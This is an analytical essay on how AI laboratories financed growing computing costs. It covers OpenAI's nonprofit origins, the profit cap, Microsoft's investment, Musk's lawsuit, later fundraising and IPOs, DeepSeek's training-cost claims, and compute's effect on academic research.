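In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $10 million a year for three years, which was a very large gift. Cheaper chips and better algorithms reduce the cost of every run, but they also benefit a laboratory's rivals. A laboratory that wants to stay at the front therefore has to match whatever its richest rival is willing to spend. OpenAI's richest rival was Google, which could pay for research from its profits. Fortune (2019) noted that many corporate laboratories belonged to companies with their own clouds and did not pay market rates for server time.

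OpenAI's founders had planned to raise $100 million. Musk thought that would sound hopeless, urged them to announce $1 billion, and offered to cover whatever others didn't give. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, according to a second post by OpenAI (2024), *OpenAI and Elon Musk*. The trial judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, put Musk's share at about $38 million in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026, reproduced by FindLaw). With either figure, total donations came to roughly an eighth of the promised $1 billion.

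The tax returns show how quickly computing overtook staff as OpenAI's main expense. Figures are in millions of dollars. ProPublica's summary of the returns doesn't list cloud computing separately for the first two years, so for those years the table gives the most OpenAI could have spent on it.

| Year | Revenue | Total spending | Pay | Cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | At most 4.6 |
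| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 | At most 12.9 |
| 2018 | 50.0 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 30.6 |

In 2018 cloud computing made up 59% of OpenAI's spending, the same share as pay in 2016. The detailed return in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* also shows that $20 million of 2018 revenue was a gift pledged in 2017. Without it, revenue would not quite have covered the cloud bill.

In December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years, even with aggressive growth. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $5 million, much less than the 2018 cloud bill, so donors could have paid for that run, though perhaps not for all the experiments leading up to it. OpenAI wanted billions for the runs it expected to need afterward. Its case to investors therefore depended on a forecast that scaling up would keep improving results, which few people outside the company believed at the time.

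### The ways to pay that OpenAI considered

The founders first tried to get computing cheaply. In 2016 Amazon was providing OpenAI with $50 million worth for $10 million, and Altman then negotiated what he called a $50 million donation of computing from Microsoft over three years. The Dota project soon needed more. In June 2017 Musk asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, for 10,000 servers with the latest GPUs. The discounts OpenAI wanted were worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft was unimpressed with OpenAI’s early work*. Jason Zander, a Microsoft cloud executive, called the cost a "non-starter", and OpenAI took the project to Google, becoming a customer of the company it had hoped to beat to AGI.

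Relations with Microsoft were no better in January 2018. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI was treating the company like "a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs". Harry Shum, who ran Microsoft's AI research, had visited OpenAI a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. They worried mainly that OpenAI might leave for Amazon and criticize Microsoft as it left.

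In July 2017 the founders also discussed merging with Cerebras, a startup designing a chip for neural networks. Sutskever thought that exclusive access to its chips, if they worked, would put OpenAI far ahead. The conversation with Musk about the merger turned to OpenAI's legal structure, and Brockman reported that Musk now doubted whether OpenAI should be a nonprofit. Brockman expected a for-profit company to start in 2018, combining research and hardware, and a government project to follow later.

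Negotiations over the for-profit company broke down in September. Musk wanted to be chief executive, to control the board initially and, according to an associate, to own 50–60% of the shares. He also had his wealth manager register a company for the purpose. Sutskever and Brockman objected that these terms could give one person absolute control of AGI, which they had started OpenAI partly to prevent. They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive. Musk answered within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit, and Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

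OpenAI's leaders then considered selling a digital coin to the public. In January 2018 Musk refused to support this, predicting a "massive loss of credibility", and Brockman wrote that the others had come to a similar view. Musk preferred to make OpenAI part of Tesla, his car company, which would have given it a budget of $1 billion at once and more each year. OpenAI's staff did not want to work at Tesla. Musk left the board in February.

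Brockman had meanwhile been talking to possible backers, and found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". In practice, this was why the nonprofit could not simply ask for more. Investors can justify a much bigger gamble than donors because they might make a fortune if the laboratory succeeds, whereas a donor who gives $100 million gets nothing back.

Musk disagreed with the others about who should control OpenAI, but he agreed with them about how much money it would need. In December 2018 he wrote that several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI had no chance of mattering without billions every year.

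### How the profit cap worked

On March 11, *OpenAI LP* (OpenAI, 2019) announced OpenAI's solution, a new company that could take investors' money and give employees shares in its profits, under the control of the nonprofit's board. OpenAI explained that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computation, and that it needed to spend billions on cloud computing, supercomputers and staff. Shares also helped with hiring. Brockman had told Musk that when people left OpenAI, it was almost always over pay.

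The company capped what each investor could earn. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times their investment, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. If someone invested $10 million and their share of the profits eventually came to $3 billion, they would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion. The cap would reduce investors' returns only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable companies in history, which its founders thought would happen if it built AGI.

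Other rules were meant to protect the nonprofit's purpose. Only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake, and members with a stake could not vote when investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors had to sign papers accepting that the mission came first, even if they lost money.

Later investors negotiated their own limits. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* cites Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was by then in single digits. Microsoft's first investment allowed it to receive up to 20 times its money, and its second, in 2021, up to six times. But a lower multiple on a much larger investment can still allow a very large return. An OpenAI representative testified that the company's total cap was "north of $250 billion", and investors had to receive that much before the nonprofit got the remainder. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, noted in July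 2019 that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies, and she doubted that it was very constraining or very altruistic.

### Why Microsoft invested after all

In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion, less than two years after Zander had called a much smaller request impossible. Fear of Google was one reason. In a June email to Nadella and Bill Gates, Scott wrote that competitors' progress had made him "very, very worried" (Confino, 2024, *A 2019 email from Microsoft’s CTO to CEO Satya Nadella*). He had compared how Google and Microsoft trained models and found large gaps. Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board for the money, warning that building the same expertise alone would be slow and risky. Gates still wanted Microsoft to build it alone. Nadella testified that he and Scott chose OpenAI because they found its work on transformers and language models more promising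 than the alternatives.

The deal also suited Microsoft's cloud business. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier, so OpenAI would spend much of the money it raised on Microsoft's service. Scott wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data center to build. Hood expected far more from cloud revenue than from any capped return. In 2017, supplying OpenAI with computers had looked like an expense to Microsoft, because OpenAI was asking for a discount and offering mainly publicity.

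The founders had refused to give Musk control, but raising so much from one company gave Microsoft considerable power. Major decisions, such as a merger or a change of structure, needed approval from partners who had contributed most of the capital, and Microsoft had contributed 85%. If its $1 billion was 85% of the total, everyone else had invested only about $180 million, so OpenAI had found just one backer on the scale it wanted, even with profits to offer. According to GeekWire's report of Scott's testimony, the two companies built a supercomputer within six months, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 on it.

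### Musk's explanation

Musk argued in court that OpenAI's leaders had used his donations to build a charity and then turned it into a business. His lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accused them of "personal self-enrichment", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. OpenAI answered that a nonprofit could not have raised enough capital to develop advanced AI, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026).

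Brockman's private notes are the best evidence for Musk's case. In September 2017, while weighing Musk's terms, he wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November he and Altman assured Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit. Afterward Brockman wrote that if they changed the structure three months later, "it was a lie", and that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt". Days later he added that it would be nice to be "making the billions". At the trial, Musk's lawyer questioned Brockman about a fortune of $30 billion, Local News Matters reported.

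OpenAI's selection of emails supports part of this. Sutskever and Brockman admitted to Musk and Altman in September 2017 that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had influenced their decisions. When Scott, an outsider, heard in March 2018 that OpenAI planned a commercial venture, he wondered whether its big donors knew, since he couldn't imagine they had meant to fund a "closed, for profit thing". He testified in 2026 that he had been thinking of his friend Reid Hoffman, an investor, and had later learned that Hoffman was putting money into the new company.

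The timing favors OpenAI's account of why it needed capital. Sutskever made his case for much larger experiments in June 2017, before the argument over shares, and the cloud bill then grew much as his reasoning implied. Musk agreed about the cost and wanted a for-profit company himself, as long as he controlled it. The cost of computers explains why OpenAI's leaders needed investors, but not why a founder's stake had to be worth billions, especially when Altman told Musk in 2022 that he had no shares at all. It also doesn't excuse giving a donor assurances that one of them privately doubted. The need for computers and the wish to get rich were both reasons to create a for-profit company, so Brockman could sincerely have had both motives.

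The trial did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. On May 18, 2026, a jury of nine took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. He had filed the case in 2024, and the limit was three years, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Altman had sent him draft terms for the new company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019, and Musk replied to neither. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding and dismissed the claims. The jury also did not rule on whether Microsoft had helped OpenAI break its promises, or on OpenAI's defense that Musk had tried to hire away its staff for a rival business, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

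## How labs have paid for scale since 2020, and what that did to other research

At Musk's trial in May 2026, Brockman testified that OpenAI's computing costs had grown from about $30 million in 2017 to tens of billions of dollars in 2026. Sina's *OpenAI总裁：今年预计在算力上花费500亿美元* (2026) gives the 2026 figure as $50 billion in its headline. By that figure, costs grew about 1,700-fold in nine years, or about 2.3-fold a year.

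Brockman's starting figure looks too high, because OpenAI's 2017 tax return implies that it spent at most $12.9 million on cloud computing that year. Brockman may have been thinking of 2018, when the bill was $30.6 million, or counted computing that OpenAI got at a discount. The bill grew about 2.5-fold a year, starting from either the 2017 or the 2018 tax return figure.

Annual spending is now five times the $10 billion that Sutskever thought would buy all the hardware needed for AGI. But his estimate covered machines for research, while much of today's spending goes toward answering customers' queries.

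### Training the next model and serving the current one

A lab pays to train a model before the model earns anything. The cost of serving users comes later and rises with use, so subscription fees can cover it. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of the spending went to research and development, including researchers' pay and computing. For 2024, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing, of which about $2 billion went to serving users. Most of the rest paid for experiments, and a minority paid for the final training runs of released models.

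In a 2025 interview with John Collison of the payments company Stripe, Amodei explained how a lab could lose more money every year even if every model it trained was profitable. His simplified example assumes that each model costs ten times as much as the last and earns twice its cost the following year. It ignores the cost of serving users. The fourth row adds what would happen if spending on training stopped growing.

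| Year | Revenue from last year's model | Cost of training the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | $100 million | −$100 million |
| 2 | $200 million | $1 billion | −$800 million |
| 3 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 4 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

On this account, heavy losses can mean either that a lab is growing fast or that its models don't earn back their cost, and an outsider who sees only yearly totals can't tell which. The example also assumes that customers will keep paying for a model long enough for it to earn twice its cost, before a rival offers something as good for less.

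### Four ways to pay

OpenAI relied first on Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in 2019, another $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. By then ChatGPT, released in November 2022, had attracted a great many users, and OpenAI began to raise money from a wider group of investors, who wanted ordinary shares. In 2025 the Japanese investment company SoftBank agreed to lead a $40 billion round, but it could cut its contribution sharply if OpenAI had not changed its corporate structure by the end of the year.

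In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose along with profit. The change removed the cap on investors' profits. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the cap in return for about 26% of the shares, and it still appoints the board. Microsoft received about 27%. In early 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which Stan calls the largest private raise on record.

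Some of this money goes back to the investors who supplied it. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Microsoft received close to half of everything OpenAI spent in 2025. If a supplier invests $10 billion in a customer that spends it all on the supplier's computers, the supplier reports $10 billion of sales although nobody outside the arrangement has bought anything. Such deals can be sensible, as Microsoft's first one was, but they make demand for AI computing look stronger than it is until users' payments replace the investors' money.

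Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, had a similar arrangement with more than one partner. By early 2025 Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google about $3 billion, and both also rented it computers. Anthropic now depends on these companies for sales too. Nearly half its revenue comes through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (2026), which describes the filing Anthropic made in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

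Anthropic's public offering in November raised about $93.5 billion. A group of suppliers, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and several other chipmakers, bought another $26 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026).

Google DeepMind has not had to look for investors. Google covered DeepMind's losses, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a $100 billion profit in 2024, but even Alphabet has found the recent growth in spending hard to cover. Fortune reported that Alphabet planned up to $205 billion of capital spending for 2026, and The Next Web reported in October that the building boom had pushed Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, below zero.

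Musk started xAI in 2023, raised money from investors and lenders, and built a huge data center called Colossus in Memphis. In February 2026 xAI became part of SpaceX, his rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Musk had proposed a similar arrangement for OpenAI in 2018, with Tesla as the parent company. SpaceX also rents out its computers. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for access to the Colossus clusters, according to inter.capital, although either side can leave with 90 days' notice. SpaceX therefore earns money from scaling even when customers prefer a competitor's model to xAI's.

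### OpenAI's plan to 2030

In February 2026 OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. A July presentation gave $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The increase may be smaller than it looks, because the July figure covers infrastructure as well as computing power and the February one may not. The same summer, Hess (2026) gave a third figure, $750 billion, in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

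OpenAI's forecast for its cash burn (spending minus income) from 2026 to 2030 moved the other way, falling from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July. Both changes are possible at once because partners pay for much of the construction. The partners therefore take on some of the risk, because they will have spent the money whether or not OpenAI can afford to use what they build.

OpenAI projected revenue of about $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030, about what all of Alphabet took in during 2024. Revenue would have to grow by about 77% a year. With steady growth, the five years would bring in:

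36 + 64 + 112 + 198 + 350 = $760 billion

That is about $100 billion less than the computing bill, before staff costs. The required growth is slower than OpenAI's growth so far, but tripling a large revenue is much harder than tripling a small one. OpenAI's revenue rose from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026), and the forecast for 2026 is 2.8 times the 2025 figure.

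Landymore reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026) that OpenAI ended November with revenue at an annual rate of about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below its target. Insiders blamed a disappointing reception for GPT-6.2. OpenAI was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Two months are too short to establish a trend, and the company expects more revenue from advertising and cybersecurity products. Still, the shortfall shows how a single unpopular model can upset a plan that depends on rapid growth every year.

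### Whether the spending can pay without AGI

Anthropic offers the best evidence that revenue can pay for scale. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this was an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that convert into shares. The operating loss was $693 million, so revenue covered about 96% of all operating costs, including research.

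Computing is Anthropic's largest expense. In the last quarter of 2025, the company earned about 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. In the second quarter of 2026, it earned more than two dollars for each dollar spent, with $11.6 billion in revenue and $5.6 billion in computing costs, according to Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026). Its customers were paying for models that are not AGI by most definitions.

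The third quarter was harder for both companies. The table puts their results beside the computing they plan to buy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.8 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | About 50% | 45% |
| Operating result | Loss of at least $10.9 billion | Profit of about $1.8 billion, after adjustments such as leaving out stock pay |
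| Future computing | $856 billion planned by 2030 | $630 billion under contract |

OpenAI's loss comes from Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). His December article gives $13.5 billion for what seems to be the same quarter, perhaps because the lower figure leaves out some costs. Anthropic's third-quarter results come from Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He puts commitments at about $800 billion, while Tully puts them at $630 billion.

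Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of the contracts in Tully's total, or $441 billion. That is more than six years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. Its customers have not made similar commitments, as Kahn pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026). A laboratory has to reserve computers years before it knows how many it will need. In his February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said that a company that bought computing for tenfold yearly growth would go bankrupt if revenue grew only fivefold. He can therefore believe in scaling and still limit how much computing he buys.

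OpenAI's plan looks harder to pay for by Anthropic's standard of two dollars of revenue for each dollar of computing. Spread evenly over five years, $856 billion is $171 billion a year, so OpenAI would need about $350 billion in revenue every year. It expects to reach that level only in 2030.

Investors had similar doubts in the autumn. Shares of CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN, which rent out computers for AI, fell more than 30% in October as investors compared spending with revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). An index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported. Some of the fall had other causes. Reuters noted that investors also feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction.

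The doubts did not apply equally to every company. On November 18 Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the expected range, according to ABC15's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), though the resulting valuation of $1.5 trillion was below the $2 trillion some had hoped for. By December 1 the share price had risen to more than $110. Share prices are also poor evidence about scaling, because a technology can work exactly as predicted while investors overpay for it, as many did for internet companies in the 1990s.

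So a laboratory can come close to covering its present costs without AGI. The plans for 2030 need far more revenue than today's models earn. That revenue might come from ordinary software that does a large share of office work but does not learn as people do. Anthropic, however, does not seem to be counting on today's kind of product. Mowshowitz reads its filing as a plan to have models do the research that produces better models, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails.

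### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory backed by a hedge fund, released a model called V3 and reported that training it had cost $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training compute is usually estimated at six operations per active parameter per token, which gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek therefore used about ten times GPT-3's training compute for roughly what GPT-3 was estimated to have cost in 2020.

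In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3 that came close to OpenAI's o1. On January 27 the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value. If a leading model could be built for $6 million, laboratories that had raised billions appeared to have wasted most of the money, and Nvidia would sell far fewer chips.

But the $5.6 million figure covers only the final training run, so it isn't comparable to a competitor's whole budget. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. Epoch AI estimated that such work made up most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. DeepSeek also based the figure on a rental price, although it owned its machines. SemiAnalysis estimated that it had spent about $1.6 billion on servers.

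Amodei replied that even the cost of the final run was not far below the existing trend. In an essay published that month, he put the training cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars, estimated that the cost of a given level of ability falls about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be about as good as American models seven to ten months older. If the older model cost $30 million, the trend alone would reduce the cost of matching it ten months later to 30 ÷ 4^(10/12) = $9.4 million. DeepSeek's final run cost less than that, but more than half as much. Amodei had an interest in this conclusion, since DeepSeek was a competitor and the essay argued for stricter controls on exporting chips to China, but his estimate of the trend is within the range that other researchers have found.

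Cheaper training also doesn't have to reduce spending. A lab that can train the same model for a quarter of the price can keep its budget and train a much better one. Labs did this after 2025, as OpenAI's projections show. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was getting advanced chips, never money.

These replies succeed in defending the link between scale and ability, but they do less to defend the investment. A lab that follows spends less than one that leads, partly because it can train on the leader's output, as OpenAI accused DeepSeek of doing. In Amodei's example, each model has to earn twice its cost within a year. If a competitor can offer something similar after eight months at a fraction of the price, the leader may have to cut prices before its model has earned back its cost, and so miss out on the profits even if it is right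 about scaling.

### The hardware lottery

The money has also affected which ideas researchers can test. In "The Hardware Lottery" (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, not because it is better. One of her examples is backpropagation, which had to wait decades for GPUs, chips that companies had developed for video games. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats in videos. A year later, other researchers did similar work with a handful of GPUs.

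A neural network's computation is mostly parallel arithmetic, which GPUs do quickly. In a search for a short program, each candidate program takes its own path through the instructions, so much of the chip sits idle. A dollar spent on GPUs therefore buys more progress for a neural network than for Chollet's kind of search, even if the two methods are equally good in principle. Hooker worried that the problem would get worse as companies designed chips for the networks they already used.

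In the 1980s, several companies sold computers designed to run Lisp, the main language of symbolic AI, but cheaper general-purpose machines soon overtook them. Ordinary processors then became thousands of times faster, and Cyc could use every improvement. Faster chips would have helped Cyc with long chains of reasoning, but people would still have had to write its tens of millions of rules.

The hardware lottery also doesn't fully explain the success of transformers. They suit GPUs better than recurrent networks do because they can process all the words of a training text at once. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared the two by the number of operations needed, which ignores how well each uses a chip, the transformer still had a growing advantage. A milder version of Hooker's argument applies here, since researchers have put far more effort into tuning transformers than into tuning their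 rivals.

LeCun and Sutton have less reason to complain about hardware, because JEPAs and reinforcement learning agents are also neural networks and run on the same chips as language models.

### What universities can no longer test

Universities can't afford the chips. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in Science in 2023 that companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. The share of new American AI PhDs who went to work in industry rose from 21% in 2004 to about 70% in 2020. In 2024 Princeton announced a cluster of 300 Nvidia H100 chips for its language research, a large purchase for a university, while Meta planned to have 350,000 H100s by the end of that year.

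With 300 such chips, researchers can still try new ideas cheaply, as Sutskever argued, but they can't find out which ones would help a large model much more than a small one. They have to persuade a company to run that test, and the company has good reason to favor changes to the model it already sells.

At least one rival approach had plenty of computing power. DeepMind had a wealthy parent company for years before GPT-3, and it spent the money mainly on reinforcement learning, planning and ideas from neuroscience. That work produced AlphaZero and Agent57, but no agent that could handle as wide a range of tasks as a language model. This was a fairer test than most research programs get, and the result counts against the view that reinforcement learning without pretraining lacked only money. It is weak evidence about program synthesis or learned world models, which received much less money.

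### Chollet's charge

In a June 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said that "OpenAI basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years", a remark that Afifi-Sabet revisited in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (2026). Chollet's reasons were that OpenAI's success had led laboratories to stop publishing their best research, and that language models had taken attention and money away from everything else.

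The first complaint is well supported. OpenAI published the design and size of GPT-3 but neither for GPT-4, and its competitors also became more secretive. Outside researchers then had to rediscover methods the companies already knew. But the methods did not stay secret long enough to support Chollet's estimate. OpenAI announced o1 without revealing its method, and four months later DeepSeek published a detailed recipe for a reasoning model.

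The second is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what researchers would have done without ChatGPT. Chollet gave no calculation for his estimate of five to ten years, so the figure is a guess. He made the remark six months before o3 did well on his own test, when he still thought language models were a detour. If the systems that have since nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 are on the way to AGI, OpenAI probably brought it closer. If they lack something essential, Chollet may still be right that OpenAI delayed it.

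The boom in language models has also made investors willing to fund alternatives. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its first round, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $2 billion in 2025, according to TMTPost. Chollet started a company, Ndea, in January 2025 to work on program synthesis. Investors would probably not have made such bets in 2015, when OpenAI's founders could not collect the $1 billion they had announced.

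AMI Labs' first funding round raised about 36 times what OpenAI spent in all of 2017. That is enough to train models far larger than GPT-3 and to find out whether LeCun's methods keep improving with scale, but it would cover only about a week of OpenAI's 2026 computing bill. If world models turn out to need as much computation as language models did, LeCun will have to raise money on the same scale as the companies he criticizes before he has a product to sell.
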